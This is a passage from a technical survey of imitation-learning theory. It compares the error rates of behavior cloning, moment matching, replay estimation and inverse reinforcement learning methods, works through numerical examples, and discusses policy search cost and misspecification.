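Cloning therefore uses what the expert did in each recorded state but ignores the dynamics, and moment matching does the reverse. Training both and keeping the better policy doesn't solve the problem. If a coin toss at the start of each episode decides whether the learner faces the drone example or the environment that is hard for cloning, moment matching does badly in the drone episodes and cloning does badly in the others.

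### Replay estimation

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues combined the two kinds of information in an algorithm called Mimic-MD, which requires a known transition rule and a deterministic expert. Replay estimation extends it to environments that are too large for a table. It leaves the matching game as it is and improves the estimate of the expert's moments:

1. Split the recordings into two halves, D₁ and D₂.
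2. Train a clone on D₁.
3. Use D₁ to build a membership oracle M(s, t), a function between 0 and 1 that is high where the clone probably knows the expert's action at step t. With a table, M is 1 for states that D₁ contains at that step and 0 for all others.
4. Run the clone many times in a simulator.
5. Give each step of each trajectory a prefix weight P_t = M(s₁, 1) · M(s₂, 2) · … · M(s_t, t).
6. Estimate the expert's average of f at step t as the average of f · P_t over the simulated runs plus the average of f · (1 − P_t) over D₂.
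7. Solve the matching game with these estimates in place of the raw averages.

The weight is a product because the clone must have behaved like the expert at every step up to the current state. If it took a wrong action earlier, it may still reach a familiar state, but with the wrong frequency. The split also matters because, with a table, every state in D₁ has M = 1, so the second average would be zero if it were computed from D₁.

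In the drone example, the clone has learned the right action once D₁ contains a flight that starts among trees. Ten thousand simulated flights then reduce the typical error in the share of flights that start among trees from 5 percentage points to 0.5, and the learner gains almost nothing from the wrong action.

The rate follows from how rarely the estimate needs D₂. By step t, the expert has left the known states with probability at most about |S|T/N. The recordings estimate only this rare part, and the typical error for a share q is √(q/N). The same sum over states as before gives an error of about |S|√T/N per step, and T steps give |S|T^1.5/N. The full bound, up to logarithms, is

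J(π_E) − J(π) ≲ min( |S| · T^1.5/N , T · √(|S|/N) )

*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) proved that Mimic-MD can run efficiently and that T^1.5/N is the best possible worst-case dependence with three or more states, even when the learner knows the transition rule. In a special case with three states and a reward only at the end, it achieved a 1/N dependence if the expert is optimal for the true reward. Knowing that the expert is optimal does not help when the transition rule is unknown.

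The table shows the rates at T = 100, without constants or the number of states.

| Method | Rate | N = 100 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | T²/N | 100 | 1 |
| Empirical moment matching | T/√N | 10 | 1 |
| Replay estimation | min(T^1.5/N, T/√N) | 10 | 0.1 |

With 100 demonstrations, the rate for cloning equals the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. Cloning's rate equals that of moment matching at N = T², which is 10,000 here. Replay estimation starts to improve on ordinary moment matching at N = T. Including the number of states, |S|, in the rates changes these thresholds to |S|T² and |S|T.

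These guarantees assume a deterministic expert, a policy class that contains the expert's policy, a moment class that contains the reward, and an accurate simulator. If the expert acts at random, the clone may have the wrong action probabilities even in recorded states, and replaying it would repeat that error many times. The simplest form of the bound also assumes unlimited simulated runs. Using only n runs adds an error of about T/√n, so preserving the 0.1 in the table takes about a million.

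Outside the tabular setting, the oracle cannot look up whether a state is in the data. Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues then set M to 1 where the clone prefers one action by a wide margin. If few states lie near a decision boundary, and training recovers the parameters of the expert's policy as fast as it reduces classification error, they obtain

gap of replay estimation ≲ (bound for moment matching) × √( (bound for cloning) / T )

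With the entries for N = 10,000, this gives 1 × √(1/100) = 0.1, as in the table. Recovering parameters is demanding, because a clone can correctly classify every state the expert visits even if some of its parameters remain undetermined. Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues leave open whether low classification error would be enough.

### Replay estimation on simulated robots

Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues ran experiments on control tasks with about 1,000 steps, using at most 20 demonstrations and 100 simulated runs of the clone. They tried four membership oracles. An idealized one measures the distance between the clone's action and the expert's, which would normally require an interactive expert. The three practical ones measure the clone's uncertainty instead. One trains a second network to predict the clone's outputs on the expert's states and checks where the prediction fails. The other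 two train several clones from different starting weights and use either the variance of their actions or the largest disagreement between any two. The largest disagreement tracked the idealized oracle's weights best.

With twelve demonstrations on a nearly deterministic task, replay estimation reliably matched the expert with every oracle, while ordinary moment matching made little progress. Replay estimation also did better than moment matching on walking and hopping robots with noisy dynamics. Both methods beat cloning after a tiny change to the robots' initial velocity.

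The moment-matching baseline was strong. It replaced GAIL's Jensen-Shannon objective with an IPM and added a gradient penalty, a more sample-efficient policy optimizer and a faster-converging update rule. After the paper first appeared, Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues tuned the baseline further and fixed bugs in their own method, replay estimation. On the noisy tasks, these changes raised the baseline's scores and lowered replay estimation's, but replay estimation still had a significant advantage.

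The worst-case rates do not explain this advantage. With T = 1,000 and N = 20, T^1.5/N is about 1,600, which exceeds the largest possible loss, so the minimum in the bound is the ordinary matching rate. Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues suggest that variation in the starting state is enough for replay to improve the estimate even when the dynamics are nearly deterministic. The experiments support smoothing the moments in practice, but they use too few demonstrations to test the improved exponent, which applies when N > T.

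### Cloning with a logarithmic loss

Foster and colleagues show that whether cloning does poorly on long tasks, as the T² in its rate suggests, depends on how the learner represents its policy. They study cloning with the logarithmic loss, which sums −log π(a_t|s_t) over all recorded steps. Minimizing this loss is maximum likelihood estimation of the distribution over whole trajectories.

A simple version of their argument uses a finite class Π of deterministic policies that contains the expert's. Let ρ be the probability that the learner would disagree with the expert at least once in an episode. On the other episodes they behave identically from start to finish. If R is the largest possible total reward, the imitation gap is at most R · ρ. A policy with disagreement probability ρ fits all N recordings with probability (1 − ρ)^N, which is at most e^(−ρN). Summing over the policies in Π shows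 that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that fits all the recordings satisfies

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ R · log(|Π|/δ) / N

With 1,000 candidate policies, R = 100 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 9.9 points for 100 demonstrations and 0.099 for 10,000. The horizon affects the bound only through R. If an episode can earn up to one point per step, then R = T and the required number of demonstrations grows linearly with the horizon. If the total reward has a fixed bound, such as one point for finishing the task, the required number does not depend on the horizon.

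The same count works for cloning that minimizes the number of errors, provided that some policy fits the data perfectly. The logarithmic loss extends it to classes that include random policies. In that setting, Foster and colleagues prove a bound of 8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/N for deterministic experts. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance between distributions over whole trajectories.

### Why the quadratic lower bound still holds

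The lower bound of εT² for off-policy matching applies when only the error rate ε is known, because all the errors may fall at the first step, as in CLIFF. Suppose T = 100 and N = 10,000. The classical analysis limits the error rate to about 1/N = 0.0001, whatever the horizon. A clone with that error rate could still fall at the first step with probability p = εT = 0.01, which would make its expected loss pT = εT² = 1 point.

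But a clone with p = 0.01 would disagree with about 100 of the 10,000 recordings, so training would reject it. The data limit p itself to about 1/N, which means a loss of about 0.01. A clone that makes mistakes throughout one episode in N can still have an error rate of 1/N, but it also loses only about T/N points, because its mistakes all fall in the same few episodes. The conversion from error rate to loss and the bound on the error rate are both tight, but for different clones.

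The improvement relies on the policy class staying small as the horizon grows, as it does when one set of parameters serves all the steps. Most neural-network policies work this way. If the learner fits a separate policy for each step, log |Π| adds up over the steps. With ten states and two actions, log |Π| is 6.9 for one shared policy and 693 for a hundred separate ones. The expert's action in a state at step 3 then provides no information about its action there at step 4, and the T² dependence returns. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues work in that setting, so their lower bound for offline methods and the linear rate of Foster and colleagues are both correct.

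An interactive expert can also help when the policies are separate. For those policy classes, Foster and colleagues prove that a version of DAgger with the logarithmic loss can replace R with μ, the largest loss from a single deviation. For shared parameters, they give an example with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method loses on the order of T/N points, even if the learner knows the dynamics, can ask the expert, and loses at most one point for any mistake. So there are policy classes for which moment matching cannot improve on the linear rate either.

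Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by varying the episode length and rescaling rewards so that the expert's average total stayed at most 1. The loss did not grow noticeably with episode length on a simulated walker or an Atari shooting game, but it did on a task of closing open brackets in the right order. Longer bracket sequences need a more complex expert, which they confirmed from the expert networks' weights, and the theory accounts for this complexity through log |Π|. The learner always had the same network architecture as the expert, so the tests only cover cases where the learner can represent the expert's policy.

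Continuous actions are harder because two different networks almost never choose exactly the same steering angle, so ρ is close to 1 even for an excellent clone. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) cites a proof that neither the count of errors nor the logarithmic loss is adequate for imitating a deterministic expert with continuous actions and deterministic dynamics. The walker also has continuous actions, and Foster and colleagues modeled its clone's actions as a bell curve around a mean. Its good results are therefore stronger evidence that cloning works in practice than that the theorem for deterministic experts holds.

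### Experts who act at random

Cloning loses its fast rate when the expert's choices are random. Suppose the expert who goes left 70 percent of the time earns one point on each of 100 steps for going left and nothing for going right. In 100 recordings, the share of left turns is typically off by 4.6 percentage points, so a clone that reproduces the recorded share scores 4.6 points above or below the expert on average. With 10,000 recordings, the typical error is 0.46 points. Cloning reproduces chance imbalances here, as moment matching did in the drone example, but these come from the expert's choices rather than the environment.

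For this case Foster and colleagues derive a bound of the form

√( σ² · log |Π| / N ) + R · log |Π| / N

up to constants and logarithms. The variance σ² is the expected sum of squared advantages of the expert's actions. It is zero for a deterministic expert, which leaves only the fast term. In the worst case σ is as large as T, and the required number of demonstrations becomes quadratic in the horizon even with one shared policy. If no single action changes the expert's value by more than 1, σ² is at most T and the requirement is linear again. Foster and colleagues prove a matching lower bound of order σ/√N, which also applies to methods with an interactive expert.

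| Expert, with one policy for all steps | Leading rate | N = 100 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, up to one point per step | T/N | 1 | 0.01 |
| Deterministic, total reward at most 1 | 1/N | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Random, worst case | T/√N | 10 | 1 |
| Random, each action changes the value by at most 1 | √(T/N) | 1 | 0.1 |

The entries again use T = 100 and omit constants, including log |Π|.

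The 1/N bound for cloning from Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues covers random experts, but it is compatible with the slow rate because it concerns the average over many possible data sets. In the left-right example, that average is exactly zero, because the recorded share is as likely to help the clone as to hurt it. A user with a single data set still faces the typical error of 4.6 points. Foster and colleagues suspect that the fast average rate occurs only with small tables.

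### When the reward is simpler than the policy

If cloning can be this efficient, moment matching needs another source of advantage when demonstrations are scarce. The advantage may be that the demonstrations have to narrow down a class of rewards, which can be smaller than the class of policies. A delivery driver's reward might depend on five weights for factors such as time, distance and tolls, while the best route through a city depends on thousands of details of the map. A reward-matching learner can discover those details by driving, whereas a clone must learn the route from the demonstrations.

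Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) make this division explicit in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*. Their algorithm learns a model of the environment from its own runs and uses the demonstrations only to choose the opponent's reward function. Its leading error from limited demonstrations is about σ_E · √(log |F|/N), where F is the reward class. The bound for cloning with a random expert has log |Π| in place of log |F|. The size of the class of environment models affects only how many runs the learner needs.

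In their bound, σ_E² is the variance of the expert's total reward, which includes the effect of luck in the environment. The expert in the drone example is deterministic, but its total reward is 99 or 0 with equal probability, so σ_E is 49.5. Dividing by √100 gives 4.95, the loss calculated earlier. Cloning's variance term is zero in the same example. A simple reward class therefore helps most when the policy class is large and luck has little effect on the total reward.

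Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, obtain a faster rate for matching with an entropy bonus, which is β times the policy's entropy. Their learner knows the environment. They study the game behind maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and GAIL, with rewards limited to a class of weighted sums θ · φ of d features. Earlier results for these methods had rates of 1/√N and depended quadratically on the horizon.

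Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the KL divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learner's falls as 1/N, where N is the number of demonstrations, down to a multiple of the smallest divergence possible within the reward class. The squared error in the parameter θ falls at the same rate when each direction is weighted by how strongly it affects behavior. N must exceed a threshold that depends on the features, but the demonstrations do not have to cover all states. With deterministic dynamics and an expert who fits the model, the error in θ falls as βd/N, and a lower bound shows that no estimator can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

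In the proof, the recorded feature averages are off by about 1/√N, which slightly changes the slope of the learner's objective. Because the entropy bonus makes the objective curved, the best θ moves in proportion to that error, and the excess loss near the minimum grows with the square of the movement.

This fast rate is consistent with the slow rate for the imitation gap, because the gap may shrink only with the square root of the divergence, as in the earlier bounds for GAIL and AIRL. For the 70/30 expert, increasing the number of recordings from 100 to 10,000 cuts the typical KL divergence a hundredfold, from about 0.005 to 0.00005, but brings the share of left turns only ten times closer to the expert's.

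The comparison with cloning depends on the dynamics. When the dynamics are deterministic, the entropy-regularized game has the same solution as maximum likelihood over the policies that the reward class produces. A d-dimensional linear reward class then has a rate of about d/N, as does cloning with policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is preferable when a few reward features explain the expert but the policy is hard to write down, while cloning is preferable when the policy is simple and no reward in the class produces it.

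When the dynamics are random, the two objectives differ by the sum of V(s_{t+1}) − E[V(s_{t+1})] along the recordings, which measures how lucky the recorded transitions were. This sum averages to zero over many data sets but not within one, and it is the kind of chance that misled the drone. Maximum likelihood removes the sum from the objective, but optimizing over rewards is then generally not a convex problem. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any tractable method of this kind is also statistically optimal. Their results are purely theoretical.

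*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends fast rates to an unknown environment and more general reward classes. Its algorithm penalizes both the policy's distance from a reference policy and the squared size of the opponent's reward function. After K episodes of practice, the error is of order 1/N + 1/K, even for stochastic experts. This error measures how far the learner and the opponent are from solving the penalized game, not the imitation gap.

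The penalty changes the units in which disagreement is measured, much as KL divergence does. If a test function separates the learner from the expert by Δ and the opponent incurs a penalty of αc²/2 for scaling that function by c, its best payoff is the maximum of cΔ − αc²/2 over c, which is Δ²/(2α). With α = 1, a disagreement of 0.1 therefore counts as only 0.005. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues present their rate as a property of the regularized objective that does not contradict the lower bounds for ordinary imitation.

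## What the bounds leave out: the cost of policy search and what the learner must represent

The bounds so far relate the imitation gap to the number of demonstrations and to how accurately the learner solves its matching game. They do not cover how many runs in the environment the learner needs to find a good policy. Most of them also assume that the learner can represent the expert's policy, which is often false for a small network or for a robot that is weaker than its human teacher.

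### A tree with a million paths

Swamy and colleagues illustrate how much work policy search can take with an environment called TREE. At every step the learner picks one of |A| actions, and each action leads to a state that no other path reaches. The expert always takes the rightmost branch. With 4 actions and 10 steps, the tree has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 paths.

Suppose the opponent in the reward game picks a test function that gives one point at the end of the expert's path and nothing elsewhere. The learner must find the best reply by running policies from the root. Every run that ends at another leaf earns zero, so it gives no clue to where the point is. A learner that tries the leaves in random order needs about 524,000 runs on average.

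Value matching is far easier here. In the off-policy game, the recordings supply the expert's state at each level, and the learner only has to choose among 4 actions at each one, for a total of |A|T = 40 options. The count is similar in the on-policy game if the learner optimizes over states from its earlier runs, as DAeQuIL does. Swamy and colleagues regard the looser bounds of value matching as a tradeoff for this easier search.

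*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) proves that the problem affects both the primal and the dual schemes. In the worst case, standard reward matching needs on the order of |A|^T interactions with the environment to get within half of the best possible reward. This seems wasteful in TREE, because the learner already has a recording of the right path. Standard methods use the recordings to choose the test function but not to search for a policy.

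### Keeping up with the expert

Ren, Swamy and colleagues point out in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the learner does not need the best reply. Suppose every candidate reward gives one point to the expert's leaf and two points to some other leaf. If the opponent moves the two points every round, a learner that computes best replies must search the tree again each time, and its policy jumps from leaf to leaf. A learner that stays on the expert's path never earns the two points, but it scores the same as the expert under every reward in the class.

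The general guarantee follows from a short calculation. In round i of M, the opponent picks a reward function f_i and the learner picks a policy π_i. Write J(π, f) for the expected total of f under π. Let δ_π be the average of J(π_E, f_i) − J(π_i, f_i) over the rounds, and let δ_f be the opponent's average regret per time step. Since the true reward r is one of the functions the opponent could have played in every round,

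(1/M) Σ [ J(π_E, r) − J(π_i, r) ] ≤ (1/M) Σ [ J(π_E, f_i) − J(π_i, f_i) ] + T · δ_f = δ_π + T · δ_f

The left side is the imitation gap of a learner that draws one of its M policies at random before each episode. So it is enough for the learner to do as well as the expert, on average, under the rewards the opponent picks. The search can then concentrate on behavior similar to the expert's.

### Restarting the learner from the expert's states

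One way to narrow the search is to start practice runs in the middle of a demonstration. Swamy and colleagues do this in an algorithm called MMDP (Moment Matching by Dynamic Programming), which works backward from the end of the episode:

1. The simulator places the learner in states that the expert visited at step T. The learner tries actions there and solves a matching game for that single step, which yields the policy π_T.
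2. The simulator places the learner in the expert's states at step T − 1. The learner tries an action, follows π_T for the last step, and solves a matching game over the rewards of both steps. This yields π_{T−1}.
3. The learner continues in the same way back to step 1, always finishing each run with the policies it has already trained.

In TREE, the learner now starts at each node of the expert's path and compares four branches. The number of interactions per step is at most of order T³|A|²/ε², times a logarithmic factor, where ε is the accuracy at that step. With ε = 0.1 and 10 steps, the expression equals 1.6 million per step, which is more than the number of leaves. With 20 steps, it equals 12.8 million per step, but the tree then has about 10¹² leaves.

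MMDP produces a separate policy for each step, while a second algorithm, NRMM (No-Regret Moment Matching), learns a single policy. NRMM picks a random step, places the learner in one of the expert's states from that step, tries a random action and follows the current policy to the end. The total reward is an estimate of the action's value, and the learner fits its next policy to all the estimates so far.

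The restarts bring back compounding errors. Both algorithms have a bound of ε̄T², where ε̄ is the average training error, and Swamy and colleagues prove matching lower bounds. The performance difference lemma explains the T² for MMDP. At each of the expert's states, MMDP compares the expert's action with the learner's, assuming that the learner acts afterward. This is the comparison in the off-policy value payoff, except that MMDP uses simulated runs instead of a class of candidate value functions. Training still takes place only in the expert's states, so an early mistake can take the learner to states where it wasn't trained.

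MMDP can still avoid some losses that cloning cannot. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a road with three rows, where the learner earns a point for each step in the top two rows. The expert stays in the center. Suppose the learner's policy for step 2 moves down 10 percent of the time, and all its later policies go straight. A clone goes straight at step 1, as the expert does, and over 100 steps it loses an average of 0.1 × 99 = 9.9 points. MMDP trains step 1 last, and its practice runs reveal the flaw at step 2. It therefore moves up at step 1, so a slip at step 2 only takes it back to the center and loses no points.

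To limit the compounding, Swamy and colleagues mix the two kinds of practice in a method called FILTER. Each run begins in one of the expert's states with probability α, and otherwise in a state the learner has reached. The bound is the smaller of ε̄T² and ε̄_RL · T, where ε̄_RL is the error measured over complete runs from the usual start. Low error on the mixture does not guarantee low error on either part, which limits how useful the bound is.

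In simulation, FILTER learned strong policies with fewer interactions than a well-tuned reward-matching baseline on four of five tasks. A value of α = 0.5 worked best for walking robots, and α = 1 worked best for a four-legged robot in a maze. Swamy and colleagues suggest that walking robots need to practice accelerating from rest before they can match the expert's gait, and that the difficulty in the maze is exploration. Ren and colleagues later disclosed that the strongest maze results also used expert data to train the value network. When they trained the value network without expert data, FILTER earned no reward on the large maze.

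### Mixing expert data into the search

Restarts need a simulator that can begin in any state, and a real robot can't start in the middle of a stride. Ren and colleagues instead keep the usual starting states and mix the expert's transitions into the data for policy search. Their first algorithm, HyPE (Hybrid Policy Emulation), alternates between a small update to the opponent's reward function and a round of reinforcement learning. In each round, the value network trains on equal amounts of the learner's and the expert's data.

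In TREE, for example, the last recorded transition shows that the rightmost branch leads to the point, so the value network assigns that branch a value of 1. The next update passes this value to the branch before it, and ten updates carry it back to the root. The learner does not have to find the right leaf by chance first. SQIL and AdRIL already mixed the two kinds of data, but without analyzing how this affects the guarantee.

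With m updates of the value network per round, HyPE's bound on the imitation gap is of order T²/√m plus the opponent's regret. Ren and colleagues conclude that m must grow as T² for the gap to stay linear in the horizon. Reducing the first term to one point over 100 steps would take about 10⁸ updates per round, ignoring constants. The bound also requires the expert's policy to be in the learner's class, an environment of limited complexity, and a value class that is Bellman complete, meaning that looking one step ahead with any function in the class gives another function in the class.

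HyPER, the second algorithm, learns a model of the environment from both kinds of data and restarts the learner from the expert's states inside that model. The learner then runs in the real environment only to test policies and improve the model.

| Search method | What it needs besides recordings | Main terms of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward matching | Runs from the usual start, exponentially many in the worst case | ε̄_RL · T |
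| MMDP, NRMM | A simulator that can start in any state | ε̄T² |
| HyPE | Recorded actions and a Bellman-complete value class | T²/√m |
| HyPER | Recorded actions and an accurate learned model | (ε̄_π + 2√ε̄_model) · T² |

In the last row, ε̄_π and ε̄_model are the average regrets in training the policy and the model. Because of the square root, reducing ε̄_model a hundredfold reduces its term only tenfold.

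Ren and colleagues tested HyPE and HyPER on simulated walking robots with 64 demonstrations. They replaced some of the learner's actions with random ones, because plain cloning would otherwise have matched the expert. Both algorithms reached the expert's level with fewer interactions than FILTER and the other baselines, and their lead grew with the difficulty of the task. HyPER used 150,000 steps, compared with a million for the other interactive methods. Ren and colleagues suggest that the advantage over FILTER comes from using the expert's actions. FILTER uses only the expert's states, so unlike HyPE it can learn from demonstrations that don't include actions.

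The large maze was much harder. HyPE made some progress but did worse than cloning, which needs no interaction. It beat cloning only after Ren and colleagues added restarts in the real simulator. HyPER, which used restarts only in its learned model, also beat cloning, and it needed about a tenth as much interaction as HyPE with restarts to match cloning.

*Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) proposes a similar remedy. It adds expert transitions to the learner's store of experience. It also estimates values at the expert's states using the expert's recorded next action, because an untrained policy would often choose a bad one and make a good state look worthless. The method sped up learning considerably on standard robot tasks, but it has little theoretical support so far.

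### When the learner cannot follow the expert

Practice in the expert's states helps only if the learner can reach them. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot learning to dunk a basketball. If it starts near the rim, it can learn to put the ball through the hoop. But if its legs are too weak for the jump, that skill is useless, and it should have learned a layup. This is a case of misspecification, which means that the learner's policy class does not contain the expert's policy. Another case is a car whose sensors miss hand signals that a human driver would notice.

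With unlimited computation, misspecification would cause only a moderate loss. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe an algorithm called STILE that knows the dynamics and holds a tournament between all pairs of policies, looking for the one whose visits are closest to the recordings. Written with T in place of their discount factor, its imitation gap is at most about

3T · Δ + T · √(log |Π| / N)

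where Δ is the smallest total difference between the expert's normalized occupancy measure and that of any policy in Π. If Δ is 0.01 and T is 100, the first term is 3 points. But 1,000 policies already form 499,500 pairs, and a neural network can represent far too many policies for a tournament.

No efficient algorithm for policy search works in general. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a 2024 lower bound by Jia and others for environments with about 2^T states and policy classes of up to 2^T members, which is about a billion policies at T = 30. To come within a quarter of a point of the optimum, any algorithm needs a number of queries proportional to the size of the policy class. The queries can go to a simulator or to an expert who reveals the exact value of any action.

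An efficient guarantee therefore needs an assumption about the policy class. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues measure how well the class can improve on its own members at the expert's states. For a current policy π and a reward function r, write A_r^π(s, π′) for the average advantage when π′ picks the action. The policy completeness error is

ε_Π = max over π in Π, r in F of { E_s[ max_a A_r^π(s, a) ] − max over π′ in Π of E_s[ A_r^π(s, π′) ] }

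where s comes from the expert's states. The first term in braces is the improvement available to someone free to pick any action, and the second is the best improvement within the class. Their algorithm GUITAR combines restarts with a slowly changing reward function. After n rounds, and with unlimited expert data, its gap is at most

T · ε_Π + T² · ε + T · √(ln |F| / n)

More practice shrinks the search error ε, and more rounds shrink the last term, but neither affects ε_Π. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues emphasize that the error from misspecification grows linearly with the horizon. They call the policy class approximately complete if ε_Π stays bounded as T grows, but rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, so the gap cannot exceed T anyway. The bound is therefore informative only if ε_Π is well below 1. The condition can also be stricter than necessary. For example, imitation is trivial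 when the class contains only the expert's policy, yet ε_Π is large if another action does better under some reward in F.

They also change where practice starts. The best starting states are those visited by the best policy the learner can carry out. That policy is unknown in advance, but there may be recordings of a similar robot performing the task imperfectly. The value of such data depends on the largest ratio between how often the best achievable policy visits a state and how often that state appears in the data. If that policy spends 10 percent of its time in a corridor that makes up 1 percent of the data, the ratio is at least 10. In one experiment, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues blocked the expert's route through a maze with a barrier the learner could not pass. They report that, in tests like this one, restarting from states in imperfect but achievable behavior worked better than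 restarting from the expert's states.

### Representing values instead of the policy

Another response to misspecification is to stop trying to represent the expert's policy. Moulin and colleagues argue that human behavior may be inconsistent, or depend on things the recordings omit, so no manageable policy class is likely to contain it. The performance difference lemma does not require such a class and holds even if the expert's choices depend on the whole history of the episode.

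The offline algorithm SPOIL (Saddle-Point Offline Imitation Learning) solves the off-policy value game. In each round, the opponent picks the function Q in its class with the largest average of Q(s, a) − Q(s, π) over the recorded pairs. The learner then multiplies the probability of each action by e^(ηQ(s, a)) and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. For example, if Q is one point higher for left than for right, a step size η of 0.1 moves a 50/50 policy to about 52.5 percent left. After the last round, the algorithm returns one of its policies at random. SPOIL requires the opponent's class to contain the action values of every policy the learner might play, instead of requiring the learner's class to contain the expert's policy.

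Viano and colleagues weaken this requirement to a single function, the expert's own action-value function. Their algorithm OVI (On-Policy Value-Based Imitation Learning) solves the on-policy value game and therefore needs an interactive expert. For each time step t, from the first to the last, it does the following:

1. The learner runs the policies it has already trained up to step t, many times, and the expert labels the state in which each run arrives.
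2. Starting from a policy that picks every action with equal probability, the learner and the opponent play K rounds on these labels, with the same updates as in SPOIL.
3. The average of the K policies becomes the learner's policy for step t.

The layered design can use one set of labels for all K rounds because the policies that lead to step t no longer change. DAeQuIL also reuses old labels, but its policies keep changing at every step, so its guarantee assumes that the policy class contains the expert's policy.

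If Q_max is the largest possible total reward and 𝒬 is the value class, OVI reaches an imitation gap of ε after on the order of

T⁵ · Q_max⁴ · log |A| · log |𝒬| / ε⁴

expert labels. With 10 steps, a total reward of at most 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about a billion labels before logarithms and constants. A variant called OVI+ reuses the labels and collects fresh runs of the learner, which lowers the number of labels to T³ · Q_max² · log |𝒬| / ε², or about 100,000 in the example. The number of runs still grows as 1/ε⁴. For a convex value class, the original OVI also needs only about 1/ε² labels.

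The next table compares how the amount of expert data required grows when the total reward can be as large as T. It omits constants, logarithms and the sizes of the classes. For methods with a discount factor, T is the effective horizon.

| Method | What the learner must represent | Expert data |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, random expert | The expert's policy | T²/ε² trajectories |
| Abbeel and Ng, known dynamics | The reward, as a weighted sum of features | T²/ε² trajectories |
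| SPOIL, linear class | Action values of all the learner's policies | T⁴/ε² trajectories |
| SPOIL, general class | Action values of all the learner's policies | T⁸/ε⁴ trajectories |
| OVI | The expert's action values | T⁹/ε⁴ labels |
| OVI+ | The expert's action values | T⁵/ε² labels |

Value methods have a worse dependence on the horizon than policy methods, but they can use a much smaller class. Suppose a task has 100 states with two equally good actions in each, and the expert chooses between them by habit. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to choose, so the logarithm of the size of a policy class that includes them all is about 69. All these experts have the same action values, so the value class needs only one function. Viano and colleagues show that any finite policy class containing an optimal expert can be turned into a value class of at most the same size on which OVI still succeeds.

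When the expert is not optimal, however, its policy can be simpler than its action values. For example, "always drive straight" is a very simple policy, but its action values depend on every obstacle along the road.

### Why the reward class is not enough

A reward class is convenient to work with because a designer often knows what the reward depends on but not the action values. Joshi and others showed in 2026 that a reward class is enough for tasks with a single step. Viano and colleagues prove that it is not enough for two steps, even if the learner knows the reward exactly, can run its policy and can question the expert.

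To see where the difficulty comes from, suppose a driver starts at a junction and turns left or right. One turn leads to a town, worth one point, and the other to an empty field. The learner knows the town's value but not which turn leads there, and the correct turn varies by junction. Most episodes start at one familiar junction, but with probability 4ε an episode starts at one of 1,000 rare junctions instead.

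The learner can ask the expert for the right turn only at junctions it reaches. At a junction it has never seen, it has to guess, which loses half a point on average. To bring the imitation gap down to ε, it must have seen at least half of the rare junctions, which takes about 17,000 rounds when ε = 0.01. In general, the number of rounds grows in proportion to |S|/ε, where |S| is the number of states.

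This lower bound is compatible with the 2εT bound for reward matching, which applies to a policy that already solves the game to accuracy ε. In the junction example, a learner with a gap of 0.1 points has a payoff of 0.025 under the true reward, and 2 × 0.025 × 2 steps is exactly 0.1, so the opponent detects the problem and the 2εT bound holds. The lower bound counts the rounds needed to find a policy that passes the test, a search that the framework of Swamy and colleagues leaves to an oracle.

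Viano and colleagues also show that the lower bound requires either many expert labels or many runs in the environment, but not necessarily both. A reward-matching learner can explore the junctions by itself and use few demonstrations. This agrees with Li, Zhou and Zhang's earlier result, in which the complexity of the environment affects only the number of runs.

To cover every possible layout of 1,000 rare junctions, a value class would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions, and OVI's bound grows with the logarithm of that number. A small value class helps with the junction problem because whoever supplies it already knows a good deal about the dynamics.

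### Why a value class needs an interactive expert

Without an interactive expert, even a class of two value functions can fail. Suppose two roads lead to the town. The left road goes straight there, while the right road has a fork with one dead-end branch. The expert knows the correct branch, so both roads are worth one point under the expert's action values. The two functions in the class assign the same values to the roads but different values at the fork. The expert always takes the left road.

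Recordings never show the fork, so a learner cannot tell from them which function is correct. An offline learner that derives its policy from these functions must treat the two roads alike, because their values are equal. It takes each road half the time, and for at least one of the two possible forks, it picks the wrong branch at least half the time. Its loss is at least a quarter of a point, however many recordings it has. Viano and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a broad group of methods that includes SPOIL and IQ-Learn when these have only such a class.

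SPOIL's stronger assumption rules out the failure. It requires the class to also contain the action-value function of a learner that picks the dead end, and that function gives the right-hand road a value of zero. The opponent can use this function to penalize the right-hand road, so the learner goes left. Cloning also succeeds because it copies the left turn.

Cloning also fails when there are many starting points and the safe road is on the left for some and on the right for others, because the recordings show the safe road only for the starting points they contain. Viano and colleagues prove that every offline method needs on the order of |S|/ε trajectories in such a family of tasks, although the value class still has only two members. An interactive learner can ask the expert once at the fork, and from then on both roads are safe.

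The following table, adapted from Viano and colleagues, summarizes when learning is possible for multi-step tasks. "Yes" means that the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with the horizon, 1/ε and the logarithm of the size of the class.

| | Class contains the reward | Class contains the expert's action values | Class contains the expert's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline learner | No | No | Yes, with cloning |
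| Interactive expert | No | Yes, with OVI | Yes, with DAgger |

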